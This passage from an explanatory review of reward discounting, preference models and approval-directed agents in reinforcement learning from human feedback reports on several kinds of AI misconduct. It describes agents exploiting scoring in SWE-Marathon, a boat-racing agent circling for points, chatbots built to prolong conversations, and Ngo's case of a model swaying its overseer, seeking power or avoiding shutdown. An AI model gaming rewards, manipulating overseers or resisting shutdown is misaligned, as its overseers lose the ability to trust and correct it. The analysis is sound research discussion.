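If people's comparisons already reflect future outcomes, the 2017 method's long horizon counts those outcomes twice. Comparisons would reflect future outcomes if people judged how well the agent acted rather than what happened inside the clips, because a good action usually leads to good outcomes later. Knox and Stone, who had found this problem in live training, returned to it in 2022 and 2023 with new co-authors.

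### Two models of what people compare

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* calls the 2017 assumption the partial-return model. A clip's partial return, S, is the sum of the rewards inside it, and the chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(S₁ − S₂)

where logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). This is the 2017 formula in a shorter form.

The rival model uses regret, which measures how much the agent lost by not acting optimally. If nothing in the task is random and γ = 1, a clip's regret is

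regret = V*(start) − [S + V*(end)]

where V* is the best total reward that an agent could still earn from a state. The same number results from adding up the optimal advantages of the actions in the clip and reversing the sign. The chance that a person prefers clip 1 is now

P(clip 1 preferred) = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

Suppose every move gives a reward of −1 and the agent has to reach a goal. In one clip it takes two steps toward the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The first clip has a regret of 0 because both steps were optimal. The second has a regret of 4 because the agent wasted two moves and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that people will choose the first clip 98% of the time.

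The models can also favour different clips. In one of the paper's examples, one clip ends with a car about to hit a wall, and the other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The partial-return model favours the first clip because that car has lost no reward yet. The regret model favours the second because that car's position has greatly improved.

The models' predictions differ even more when outcomes are random. Suppose a gamble gives a reward of 11 or −10 with equal probability, and the safe alternative gives 0. Gambling has an average reward of 0.5, so it is the right decision and has a regret of 0 even when the agent loses. Playing safe has a regret of 0.5. Under the regret model, a lost gamble therefore has a 62% chance of being preferred to the safe choice, compared with almost no chance under the partial-return model. The researchers suspect that people can judge either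 decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and on how an experimenter asks.

The two models make the same predictions if nothing is random and both clips start in the same state and run to the end of the episode. The 2017 method did not meet the last two conditions, because it used short clips from different starting points.

### A delivery task with 50 judges

To find out which model fits people's preferences better, the researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Either one ended the episode. Each move cost $1, or $2 on brick, and some squares held a coin that earned $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. Participants played practice rounds, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips.

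The researchers discarded the answers of 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and another 35 who preferred a clip with a sheep collision to one without. The remaining 50 people made 1,812 comparisons. The researchers scored each model by its average loss, which is lower when the model assigns higher probability to the choices people made.

| Model | Loss | Rough equivalent: probability given to the actual choice |
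|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Separate weights for start, reward and end | 0.548 | 58% |

The regret model did better, but neither model predicted individual choices well. The researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree. This made it easier to tell the models apart, but it also means the losses don't show how often the difference would matter for ordinary clips.

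The last row is more informative about foresight. For that model, the researchers fitted a separate weight to each part of the regret formula. With the weight on reward inside the clip set to 1, the weight was 0.94 on the value of the final state and −0.53 on the value of the starting state. Under the partial-return model, both would be 0, and under the regret model they would be 1 and −1. People therefore gave the value of the final state almost as much weight as the reward earned during the clip, but they made only about half the regret model's correction for the value of the starting state.

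A simpler check gave a similar result. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the agent's position had improved more (p < 0.0001).

The study is good evidence that people can consider what happens after a clip ends, but weaker evidence that they usually do. The participants had just learned the rules and the payoffs, and the researchers kept only those who understood them well. The researchers had also framed the goal as maximizing the vehicle's financial outcome, which encourages people to think about the rest of the trip. On the other hand, they designed the game so that the best move would often be hard to work out, which should have put the regret model at a disadvantage. The task had no random events, so it did not test the gamble.

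### Foresight among the 2017 raters

Christiano and colleagues gave the 2017 raters different instructions, telling them to judge only what they saw in the clip. If the raters complied, their choices might express reward even though the delivery judges' choices mostly didn't. The main evidence against this is the reward shaping that raters provided in Ant and Enduro.

Ant is the weaker case. The raters were following the rule about standing upright, so the foresight came from whoever wrote the rule, and the raters may not have been thinking ahead at all. Ant's programmed reward already had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful than the raters' comparisons.

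In Enduro, the instructions mentioned only passing cars and not being passed, but raters also gave credit for getting closer to a car. This helped a great deal, because an agent that explores at random rarely passes a car and so has few successes to learn from.

Raters told to judge only the clip can still use this kind of foresight. They can see the agent gaining on another car and value that as a good position because of what it is likely to lead to, without imagining particular events after the clip, which is probably all the instruction prevented.

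Outperforming agents trained on the true reward isn't always evidence that a person looked ahead. On the robot tasks, agents trained on 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, although the simulated judge had no foresight. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the fitted function had come to assign high values to behavior that usually leads to reward. Ant and Enduro are better evidence of human foresight because agents trained on human comparisons also outperformed those trained on simulated ones, but each human result comes from a single run.

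The 2017 comparisons were therefore probably a mixture of reward and advantage, in proportions that varied by game.

### When the optimizer treats advantage as reward

The designer cannot tell from training whether a system has learned reward or advantage. The 2017 procedure fits a function whose sums over clips explain people's choices. If people compare partial returns, that function approximates reward. If they compare regret, the same code yields a function that approximates the optimal advantage, and the designer then optimizes it as though it were reward.

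Knox and colleagues proved that this mistake would be harmless if the approximation were perfect. The best action in every state would score exactly 0, and the same policies would be optimal at every γ.

The earlier choice between Take (1 now) and Wait (10 after five steps) illustrates this. In the second row of the table, the judge discounts future rewards with γ = 0.99.

| What the fitted function contains | Take | Wait | Choice at γ = 0 | Choice at γ = 0.99 |
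|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0, then 10 later | Take | Wait |
| Optimal advantage | −8.51 | 0 | Wait | Wait |

In the second row, the agent's choice depends on the judge's γ but not the designer's. A judge with γ = 0.5 would value Wait at only 0.31, giving Take an advantage of 0 and Wait an advantage of −0.69. An optimizer would then choose Take even with γ = 0.99. The later reward of 10 no longer appears in the scores, so the designer cannot make the agent more patient by raising γ.

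Nobody knows what γ to assume for the judge, or whether any single value fits. The 2022 paper notes that people don't generally discount by a constant factor per step, and it describes its own advice on discounting as speculative.

Using advantage as reward can even speed up learning. An agent that receives reward only at the goal has to discover which early moves led there, whereas advantage shows immediately whether a move was good. In 100 simulated grid worlds, Knox and colleagues found that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, learned faster with either the optimal advantage or an approximation of it fitted to 100,000 simulated comparisons than with the true reward.

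Partial foresight can be harmless too. Suppose a judge's score for each action is

r + w[γV*(s′) − V*(s)]

where s′ is the next state and w is the judge's degree of foresight. With w = 0 this is reward, and in a task without randomness w = 1 makes it the optimal advantage. A 1999 theorem by Ng and co-workers, which Knox and colleagues use for the case w = 1, implies that an action's value becomes Q*(s, a) − wV*(s), provided that the optimizer uses the same γ. The subtracted term is the same for every action in a state, so the best action stays the best for any w. A far-sighted optimizer can cope with any amount of foresight in this form, while a myopic one is sure to be right only at w = 1.

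This works because the judge takes back the credit for a good position when the agent leaves it. The delivery judges took back only part of it, weighting the final state at 0.94 and the starting state at −0.53. If an agent steps away from a square worth $40 and then steps back, the two moves cost $2, but the clip scores −2 + (0.94 − 0.53) × 40, or about +14. Live trainers created positive circuits of the same kind. The weights are averages from three-step clips, and a function fitted to single steps might not reproduce the effect, but they suggest that people's foresight may not have the harmless form.

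### Errors and the undetermined constant

Real comparisons never yield the exact advantage, and comparisons of equally long clips cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the advantage at every step. Suppose that in some state, finishing the task has an optimal advantage of 0 and going round a loop has an optimal advantage of −0.2 per step. Suppose also that the fitted function gets the difference right but adds 0.5 to every value.

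| | Finish | Loop forever |
|---|---|---|
| True advantage per step | 0 | −0.2 |
| Fitted score per step | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Return at γ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Return at γ = 0.99 | 0.5 | 30 |

A very myopic agent finishes, but it starts to prefer looping once γ exceeds 0.4, where its effective horizon is still less than two steps. At γ = 0.99, any offset above about 0.2 makes the agent prefer looping.

A negative offset causes the opposite problem in tasks where the agent should keep going. If the true advantage is 0 for continuing and −5 for quitting, an offset of −0.5 makes continuing forever worth −50 and quitting worth −5.5, so a far-sighted agent quits.

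Knox and colleagues predicted that a far-sighted agent's error would depend on the most rewarding loop. The agent would never finish if that loop had a positive total, and would always finish if the total was negative. They tested this in 90 grid worlds of 3 to 10 squares, with simulated judges who followed the regret model. For each fitted function, they compared an agent that took the highest-scoring action, which is what γ = 0 does, with one that maximized the long-run total with γ = 0.999.

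Varying the number of comparisons, the clip length and the noise gave 1,080 runs. The two agents performed differently in only 75 of them, so mistaking advantage for reward made no difference in 93% of runs. The bias for or against finishing explained 73 of the 75 differences, which went in the direction it predicted. In the other two runs, both agents did nearly perfectly. The 93% figure might not hold in larger worlds, which have many more loops.

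### Fixing the level of the scores

One remedy is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores in that state, so that the best action always gets 0. When Knox and colleagues did this in 90 small worlds, the two agents performed identically. The researchers still advise against it, because it would ruin a function that really had learned reward. In the earlier example, the agent that waited has only one action available when it receives the 10, so subtracting the highest score would turn that 10 into 0 and leave the agent no reason to wait.

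They prefer to include clips that run past the end of an episode, with each later step scored 0. In the example above, suppose the agent finishes and then rests in one two-step clip, and loops twice in another. The true totals are 0 and −0.4, so a regret-based judge picks finishing 60% of the time. With the offset of 0.5, the fitted totals are 0.5 and 0.6, which predict that the judge picks finishing only 48% of the time. To match the judge's choices, training has to push the offset toward 0. In 30 larger grid worlds, including such clips moved the highest score in each state significantly closer to 0 (p < 10⁻⁷), though not all the way.

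The 2022 study had shown how much these clips matter with human judges. In its first round of 1,437 comparisons, both clips in a pair always had the same number of moves before any ending. The researchers fitted a reward function under each model and computed the best policy for it. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal, the regret model's policy scored 0.999 and the partial-return model's policy scored −12.7. Hitting a sheep costs only $50, so a score that low must come from an agent that kept paying for moves without finishing.

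The researchers then collected a second round of comparisons, including pairs in which one clip ended a step or two earlier than the other. With all the data, the partial-return model also reached near-optimal performance. Removing only the clips that ended early brought the score back to −12.7. This failure doesn't show that the judges were expressing advantage, because comparisons of partial returns also leave the level of the scores undetermined.

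The 2022 paper acknowledges a weakness in the remedy, which assumes that people assign zero value to the time after an episode. People may instead think of a robot that finishes early as free to do another job.

### Choosing a horizon without knowing the judge

If comparisons express advantage, the best agent simply takes the action with the highest fitted score, as TAMER did, and needs no planning. Knox and colleagues favour this design when a designer is confident that people judge by regret.

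A designer who isn't sure whether comparisons express reward or advantage has a reason to keep the long horizon. With exact scores, the far-sighted agent chose correctly between Take and Wait whether the scores expressed reward or advantage, while the myopic agent chose correctly only with advantage. Knox and colleagues count this in favour of the standard method, and think it may explain why the method works so well despite assuming something that is rarely true of people.

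In an experiment in the 2022 paper, the researchers generated comparisons in 100 simulated worlds with one model, either partial return or regret, and fitted the reward function with the other. Fitting partial return to regret-based comparisons worked better than fitting regret to comparisons based on partial return. The regret model did best when its assumption was true, but its performance seems to drop more than the partial return model's when the assumption is false.

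This argument depends on the ends of episodes. Knox and colleagues found that far-sighted agents often had an arbitrary bias toward or against finishing, even with clips that ran past the end of an episode. A long horizon is therefore a reasonable default in a continuing task, but riskier when the agent is supposed to finish and stop.

### Learning a policy from advantage directly

If the fitted function is an advantage, a designer can also skip both the reward model and the optimizer. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) does this with a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In that setting, the optimal policy π and the optimal advantage determine each other:

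A*(s, a) = α log π(a | s)

where α sets the size of the bonus. The method substitutes the right-hand side into the regret model and adjusts the policy until it predicts people's choices. Suppose α = 1 and there is no discounting. If the policy gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 to the two actions in one clip, and 0.5 and 0.2 to those in the other, the products are 0.81 and 0.10. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is 0.81/(0.81 + 0.10), or 89%.

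This is supervised learning, like TAMER, with the policy in place of the reward model. It also removes the undetermined constant, because adding the same amount to every advantage would multiply all the probabilities by the same factor, and they would no longer sum to 1.

The method can still use a discount factor to weight the steps inside a clip, but no optimizer accounts for what happens after the clip ends. Only the judge can do that, as with COACH. If people actually compare partial returns, the policy learns to Take, and more practice would not correct it.

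More recent work has adopted this approach. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) presents contrastive preference learning as the way to fix two faults in the 2017 method: its doubtful model of human preference and the computational difficulty of its reinforcement learning stage. For the first, it relies on earlier criticism of the partial-return assumption.

*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) also fits a policy's probabilities directly to comparisons. Its method can compare two actions in a single state, and when no person is available, it generates the comparisons itself by picking the action with the higher estimated Q. Within one state, ranking actions by Q is the same as ranking them by advantage, so these generated comparisons account for future reward as well as the Q estimates do.

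Agents trained on these generated comparisons matched or outperformed Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm that learns from numerical reward, on six control tasks. In a grid world with random events and partly simulated comparisons, the method also did better than fitting a reward model first. These results show that a policy can learn well from judgements that already account for future consequences. They don't test whether people make such judgements, because the comparisons on the control tasks came from the agent's own value estimates.

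## Where language model training sets the horizon

A discount factor applies at each step, so its effect depends on what the designer treats as one step. For the maze robot, a step was a move. A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a conversation contains several replies. The usual training optimizes reward only through the end of the current reply, so it is myopic if each action is a whole reply, but not if each action is a single token.

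### One score for a whole reply

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the 2017 approach to a language model that continued book excerpts in a given style or summarized articles. People picked the best of four outputs, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm, trained the language model on a reward fitted to their choices. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this method for summaries of Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) extended it to requests from OpenAI's customers, producing the InstructGPT models.

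| Work | What gets one score | Length | Discount between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | A continuation or a summary | 24 tokens for continuations | γ = 1 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | A summary | Under 48 tokens intended | γ = 1 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | A reply to one prompt | Up to about 1,000 tokens | None (γ = 1) |

In each case the episode ends with the output. The InstructGPT paper calls this a "bandit environment", the standard name for a problem that is over after one action. (The paper also gives a γ of 27.8, but that is the weight on a separate training objective.)

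With γ = 1, the first token gets as much credit for the final score as the last. With γ = 0.99, the first token would get 62% of that credit in a 48-token summary and about 0.004% in a 1,000-token reply.

Discounting would also affect how much the model writes. At γ = 0.99, a score of +1 is worth 0.61 after 50 tokens but only 0.007 after 500, so a good reply would earn less if it were long. A score of −1 shrinks in the same way, so the model could reduce the penalty for a bad reply by making it longer. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) explains the common choice of γ = 1 as a way to avoid penalizing long replies.

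These episodes vary in length, and the model decides when they end. In the maze, that combination led far-sighted robots to avoid the goal. Here it does little harm, because each episode contains only one score from the reward model. Adding a constant c to every score adds c to every return, however long the reply is, so it changes no decision. The level of the scores, which comparisons cannot determine, therefore doesn't matter as long as γ = 1.

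InstructGPT's training also subtracts a small penalty at each token for diverging from the model it started with. With γ = 1, these penalties add up to the penalty for the whole reply, so training token by token has the same objective as choosing a whole reply at once.

Still, a γ below 1 can work better than γ = 1. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) compared the two settings on a sentiment task based on IMDB film reviews. Sentiment scores were about the same, but training with γ = 1 was less stable and produced significantly less natural text.

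### Three ways to credit three turns

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a program keeps crashing but doesn't include the error message. The chatbot can guess at a fix or ask for the message. Asking leads to a correct fix in the second reply and useful advice in the third, while guessing leads to two more guesses. A rater who judges each reply by itself gives the three replies 2, 9 and 9 out of 10 if the chatbot asks first, and 6, 3 and 3 if it guesses. A separate score at the end is 10 if the problem is solved and 0 if not.

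| Scheme | Credit for replies 1, 2 and 3 after asking | Credit for replies 1, 2 and 3 after guessing | Better first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per reply | 2, 9, 9 | 6, 3, 3 | Guess |
| Reward summed over turns (γ = 1) | 20, 18, 9 | 12, 6, 3 | Ask |
| One reward at the end (γ = 1) | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | Ask |

When each reply is rewarded separately, no reply gets credit for what happens later. The second reply receives a reward of 9, but the question that made it possible receives only 2. This is equivalent to setting γ = 0 across turns, even if γ = 1 across the tokens within each reply.

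When the rewards are summed, the first reply gets credit for both later replies, and the second gets credit for the third. With one reward at the end, all three replies get the same credit, even if one of them was useless. Finding out which replies made success more likely requires comparing many conversations.

Summing rewards over turns also brings back the problem of when to stop. If the user leaves after the second reply, the conversation totals 11, but a third reply raises the total to 20. A chatbot trained on these sums has an incentive to keep people talking. Subtracting 10 from every score reverses the incentive, because two replies then total −9 and three total −10. Since comparisons don't determine the level of the scores, a designer can't safely sum an existing reward model's scores over a conversation.

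### Whether raters already look ahead

The reward-per-reply scheme would lead to the right choice if the rater looked ahead. A rater who expects the question to lead to a fix might give the question 8 and the guess 4, and a myopic chatbot would then learn to ask.

Knox and colleagues suggest this interpretation in their 2023 paper on mistaking advantage for reward. ChatGPT and Sparrow, another dialogue model, were trained by treating each turn as a separate task, which they call "an unexplained decision". It conflicts with the usual use of a reward function, whose outputs are added up over the whole task. The comparisons don't help to choose γ either. Each one covers a single reply, and the first reward in a sum has a weight of γ⁰ = 1 whatever γ is, so the fitted reward model is the same for every γ, although the best behaviour may differ.

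If raters instead judge by regret, the scores are optimal advantages and γ has no effect. Developers could keep the same code and change only their explanation of why it works. They could also keep training token by token, because the user doesn't respond until the reply is complete, and Knox and colleagues regard this training as just a way to search for a high-scoring reply.

This is a plausible account of why myopic training works for chatbots, but Knox and colleagues' evidence about human judgement comes from the delivery game, not from people who rate dialogue. The question hardly arises for a summary, because the task is over once the model has written it.

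The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations list asking for clarification as helpful behaviour when an instruction is too confusing, which gives credit for a benefit that arrives only in a later turn. As with the rule about standing upright in Ant, at least some of the foresight came from whoever wrote the instructions. Raters' foresight is also limited. The InstructGPT researchers stopped asking them whether an output was "potentially harmful" because the answer required too much speculation about how people would use it.

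### Comparing finished conversations

Researchers could also lengthen the episode. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) left this as an open question for a system that summarizes parts of a book and then combines the summaries in a tree. An episode covering more of the tree would train the model on inputs closer to those it receives in use. But the same amount of computing would cover fewer trees, and the reward model would have to score text less like its training data.

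*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) moved the judgement to the end of the conversation. A judge compares two finished conversations that began from the same prompt, and the algorithm credits the result to every turn without discounting. Each complete turn counts as one action, and the critic estimates one value per turn instead of one per token.

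They argue that a rater often has to see how the user responds to tell whether a clarifying question was better than a direct answer. Their other example is a car dealer whose high opening price looks like a mistake but may be part of a strategy that gets a better final price.

In their main test, one language model taught a topic to another that played a student. They compared training on finished conversations with two ways of training on single turns. In the first, the judge compared two possible replies by their effect on the overall conversation. Knox and colleagues think raters make a similar kind of judgement. In the second, the system continued the conversation from each reply to the end, and the judge compared the results.

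Single-turn training with the forward-looking judge worked fairly well. In a separate comparison, Gemini Ultra, the language model that had also supplied the training preferences, chose the trained model's conversations over those of the original supervised model 79% of the time at 770 million parameters and 71% at 3 billion. Training a reward model on finished conversations worked better, beating the single-turn version in 55% of comparisons at the smaller size and 82% at the larger. The corresponding figures for a new algorithm that optimized the preferences directly, without a reward model, were 72% and 95%.

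Lang and colleagues suggest that it is hard to judge one reply's effect on a whole conversation. That can't easily explain why the second single-turn method also lost, since its judge saw how the conversations turned out. In a larger comparison with a different judge, the second method was about level with the first and lost to the reward model trained on finished conversations 59% of the time. Lang and colleagues also suggest that an estimate of where a reply will lead goes out of date as training changes the model, because it assumes the model will continue as it does now. This explanation fits the result better. Noise could also have contributed, since a played-out conversation is only a sample of what might follow.

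These results suggest that a forward-looking judge can make myopic training useful, but that training with a longer horizon still works better. They are weaker evidence about human raters, because language models supplied the preferences and played the students. The trained models were also small for 2024.

### Rewarding only the outcome

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces human judgement of the reply with a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem or runs tests on the model's code. The program typically returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 as the first models to use this method successfully. Such a model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Unless the developer also scores the intermediate steps, the optimizer has to determine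 which of them helped from the final reward alone.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), an open-source project of this kind, gives its settings as γ = 1 and λ = 1 (λ again sets how much training relies on the critic). With both at 1 and a single reward R at the end, the critic's intermediate predictions cancel out, and the estimated advantage of a token is

A = R − V(s)

where V(s) is the critic's prediction just before the model writes that token. Suppose the final answer is correct, so R = 1. A token written when the critic predicted a 30% chance of success gets +0.7. One written after the model has found the key step, when the prediction is 80%, gets only +0.2.

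Even with γ = 1, a λ below 1 reduces the reward's direct weight on early tokens. With λ = 0.95, that weight is only 0.6% for a token 100 places before the reward, and the rest of the credit has to come through the critic's predictions.

Lambert explains that γ = 1 is common in training from human feedback because episodes are short. This explanation applies less as reasoning gets longer, but avoiding a penalty on long replies becomes a stronger reason to keep γ = 1. Even γ = 0.999 would leave the first of 10,000 tokens with less than 0.01% of the final reward.

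*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) notes that the discount factor γ is conventionally 1 and omits it from its formulas. Other papers that don't state a discount may therefore also use γ = 1. Even when γ is stated to be 1, the training horizon still depends on where the episode ends, which might be after one reply or after a whole task.

For software agents, the whole task can be very long. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on 20 projects, such as building a C compiler, that Desai, Hu and colleagues estimated would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. The agents had 2 to 10 hours. Their score depended only on the files and software they left behind, not on the commands or reasoning they used. An average attempt involved 27.2 million tokens, counting both what the model read and what it wrote.

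This was a test of existing models, so it doesn't show how their developers had trained them. The median attempt had 2,347 steps. If a developer used such scores as rewards with γ = 0.99 per step, the first step of an attempt that long would get less than a billionth of the final reward. With γ = 0.999 it would get about 10%, and with γ = 1 every step would get the full reward, including any that had contributed nothing.

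No agent configuration in these tests succeeded in more than 30% of its attempts. In 13.8% of the 1,300 attempts, agents tried to exploit the environment or the scoring, despite the precautions Desai and colleagues had built in. If the final check misses a shortcut, a reward based only on the outcome reinforces every step that led to it.

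## Proposals to train on approval of single actions, 2014 to 2022

A developer can have someone judge each action separately, without waiting for the result, instead of rewarding only the outcome. Christiano proposed such an agent in 2014, three years before he led the comparison paper whose agents had a long horizon.

### Acting on a predicted rating

In *Approval directed agents* (2014), Christiano imagines a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur never adds up the ratings of later actions. In chess, Arthur would give up a pawn to win a queen later only if it expected Hugh to rate the sacrifice highly.

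A decision therefore has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, and Christiano conceded that the weaker of the two limits its quality. He still expected such an agent to be useful, because it mostly predicts what the overseer would say, given hours to think, powerful computers, assistants and even hindsight, without asking for an actual rating. The overseer could also rate very small decisions, such as which line of play a chess program examines next, and one approval-directed agent could help oversee a more capable successor.

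The structure closely resembles TAMER's.

| | TAMER | Approval-directed agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent predicts | The trainer's reward for an action | The overseer's rating after long thought |
| What it does | Takes the action with the highest prediction | The same |
| Weight on later signals | None (γ = 0) | None |
| Time the judge has | Under a second | Hours, with help |
| Actions the judge can rate | The ones the agent has just taken | Any action, taken or not |
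| Main purpose | Quick teaching without programming | Safety |

Christiano's 2014 essay doesn't mention TAMER, and the 2017 paper mentions it only as an earlier way to learn a reward function. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues explicitly class TAMER as an approval method, along with a 2015 system called COACH (not the algorithm of the same name by MacGlashan and colleagues). They write that approval already covers an action's long-term consequences, so the agent should optimize it with γ = 0. Knox and Stone had given much the same reason in 2009.

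The ratings have to carry more information than TAMER's, which only had to rank the actions correctly. In Christiano's example, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives 1 to the best action and 0 to the rest, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the agent crosses. If the overseer instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a collapse and 0.995 for a detour, the agent takes the detour. An agent that is unsure what rating an action will get needs the ratings to reflect how bad each mistake would be, much as action values do.

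### The case for safety

A far-sighted agent can gain by working now to change how people will judge it later, for instance by flattering the overseer. As with disabling an off switch, an agent with γ = 0 would lose immediate reward from the effort and place no value on the later gains.

Christiano makes this point by comparing his agent with AIXI, a theoretical reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power. In the version that learns from examples, the overseer can enter a rating for any past action at any time. A clever agent would eventually work out that "approval" means whatever the overseer will type in, but Christiano says that, unlike AIXI, it would make no effort to manipulate these judgements. He adds that the agent's predictions depend on its own behaviour, because what it does now affects what the overseer does later. An action can therefore influence its own rating if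 the rating arrives afterwards.

He also expected mistakes to do less damage. An agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its users and hide the problem from them. If an apathetic overseer rates actions carelessly, an approval-trained agent behaves carelessly, and people soon notice. Even if such an agent believes it should keep running, it will shut down if it predicts that its user would rate shutting down more highly.

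Judging an action also requires less knowledge than judging a whole future. In another essay, Christiano imagines an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer only has to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the agent knows. But this still requires the overseer to know everything relevant that the agent knows, which becomes difficult once the agent is more capable.

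Human ratings are expensive, so *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a way to use few of them. One learning algorithm proposes each action, and 99% of the time the system carries it out. The other 1% of the time, a second algorithm can challenge the proposal. If it does, a person scores both the proposal and the challenge, and can call on other approval-directed agents for help. The second algorithm gets 0 for not challenging, so it should challenge only when its expected score is positive. Both algorithms learn to pick single outputs that will score well.

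### Approval and the 2017 paper

The 2017 method also used human judgements sparingly, but it optimized the learned reward over a long horizon. The paper doesn't explain how this fits with approval direction, though Christiano's essays suggest he did not see the two as rivals.

In a later essay on reward engineering, he points out that no agent can learn by trial and error about consequences 40 years away, so the reward for an action has to include the overseer's predictions. He would still let the system carry out the action and show the overseer its short-term results before asking for a score. He also recommends comparing two actions instead of scoring each one, because the noise in two large scores can be bigger than the difference between them. An optimizer that looks ahead over a few seconds of play is compatible with this scheme, since the judge still has to account for everything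 that happens after that.

The same essay lists "artificially high discount rates", meaning a low γ, and partial credit for promising behaviour among the hints that help an agent early in training. Christiano thinks training should gradually replace such hints with the real objective. In this passage, he treats a short horizon as a training aid rather than a safety measure.

He also changed his mind about how to build an approval-directed agent. In 2014 he doubted that a black-box search, which selects candidate agents by their behaviour without looking at how they work inside, could produce one. In a note he added later, he wrote that it probably could, and that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, was a realistic route. This brought his proposal closer to the methods of the 2017 paper, but it doesn't explain why that paper used γ = 0.99.

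### Ngo's argument against myopic training

By 2020, several proposals for safe AI relied on myopic training. That year, Richard Ngo, a co-author of the decoupled approval paper, argued that myopic training has major drawbacks and that nobody had shown a clear safety benefit.

Training on approval demands more of the overseer. With ordinary reinforcement learning, an overseer can give a reward of 0 when the agent sends an email, wait for the reply, and then reward or punish the result. With a myopic agent, the overseer has to judge the email straight away. AlphaGo learned from a simple rule about who won, but approving each of its moves would have required someone who already understood Go at AlphaGo's level. Ngo thinks this requirement would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. He grants that for plans lasting decades, the overseer has to make predictions under either method.

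He then argues that approval can carry the same long-term incentives as reward. Let M(s, a) be any approval function, and define a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. M is then the optimal action value for R. An agent that maximizes approval one step at a time therefore behaves like one that maximizes R over a long horizon. The earlier choice between 1 now and 10 after five steps shows the formula at work. At γ = 0.99, an overseer who approves of actions according to their value gives Take 1 and Wait 9.51. After waiting one step, the best available value is 9.61, so the formula gives Wait an immediate reward of 9.51 − 0.99 × 9.61, or 0, which is what it originally paid.

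The algebra is right, but it shows only that approval *can* encourage dangerous long-term behaviour. Whether it does depends on how the overseer arrives at the ratings. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, objected that the formula would also turn approval values drawn at random into a reward function. The best policy for that reward is to act at random, and nobody expects an agent acting at random to seek power.

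Ngo answers that useful ratings would have to come from predicting consequences. For example, an overseer who cares only about berries would approve of actions to the extent that they lead to more berries. Acquiring power and avoiding shutdown both help with collecting berries, so an accurate overseer of this kind would approve of both.

He also doubts that myopic training produces a model that thinks myopically. If the approval for an action depends on where it leads, a model can predict the approval better by planning ahead. Nearly everyone in the debate accepted this, and in 2014 Christiano had already called it probably his most important open question. Carlsmith similarly argues in his later report *Scheming AIs* that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to care about what happens after the episode, even if the training episodes are short. Setting γ = 0 removes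 a direct incentive to plan for later reward, but it doesn't remove the ability to plan or guarantee that the model has no goals of its own.

Ngo argues that a model can manipulate an overseer who approves single actions. In Ngo's example, a model learns to write a bestselling novel, with an overseer who approves one paragraph at a time. The model plans a novel that contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, including the propaganda, and the predicted text sways the overseer into rating the paragraph more highly. An overseer whose predictions were too vague to reproduce the propaganda would avoid this, but would also be unable to supervise detailed work, such as making the right nuts and bolts for a rocket months before assembly.

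This dilemma assumes that an overseer who can predict well enough to supervise the agent can also be manipulated through those predictions. That seems doubtful for the rocket. An engineer can approve a bolt because it matches a design she has checked, without imagining every later action of the machine that made it. The argument is stronger for the novel, because the text is both the product and the means of persuasion. An overseer could also refuse to approve anything that depends on later steps she can't follow. The agent would then perform worse, which supports Ngo's point about lost performance but not his claim that the safety benefit disappears.

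### The replies

Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, agreed with Ngo that the overseer's job becomes harder and that myopic training needn't lead to myopic thinking. He still defended the approach, arguing that small errors in a reward can make catastrophic behaviour optimal, while small errors in approval are unlikely to. He gave the example of a boat-racing agent that went in circles because this earned more points than finishing the race. A person asked to judge each action would not have approved of the circling.

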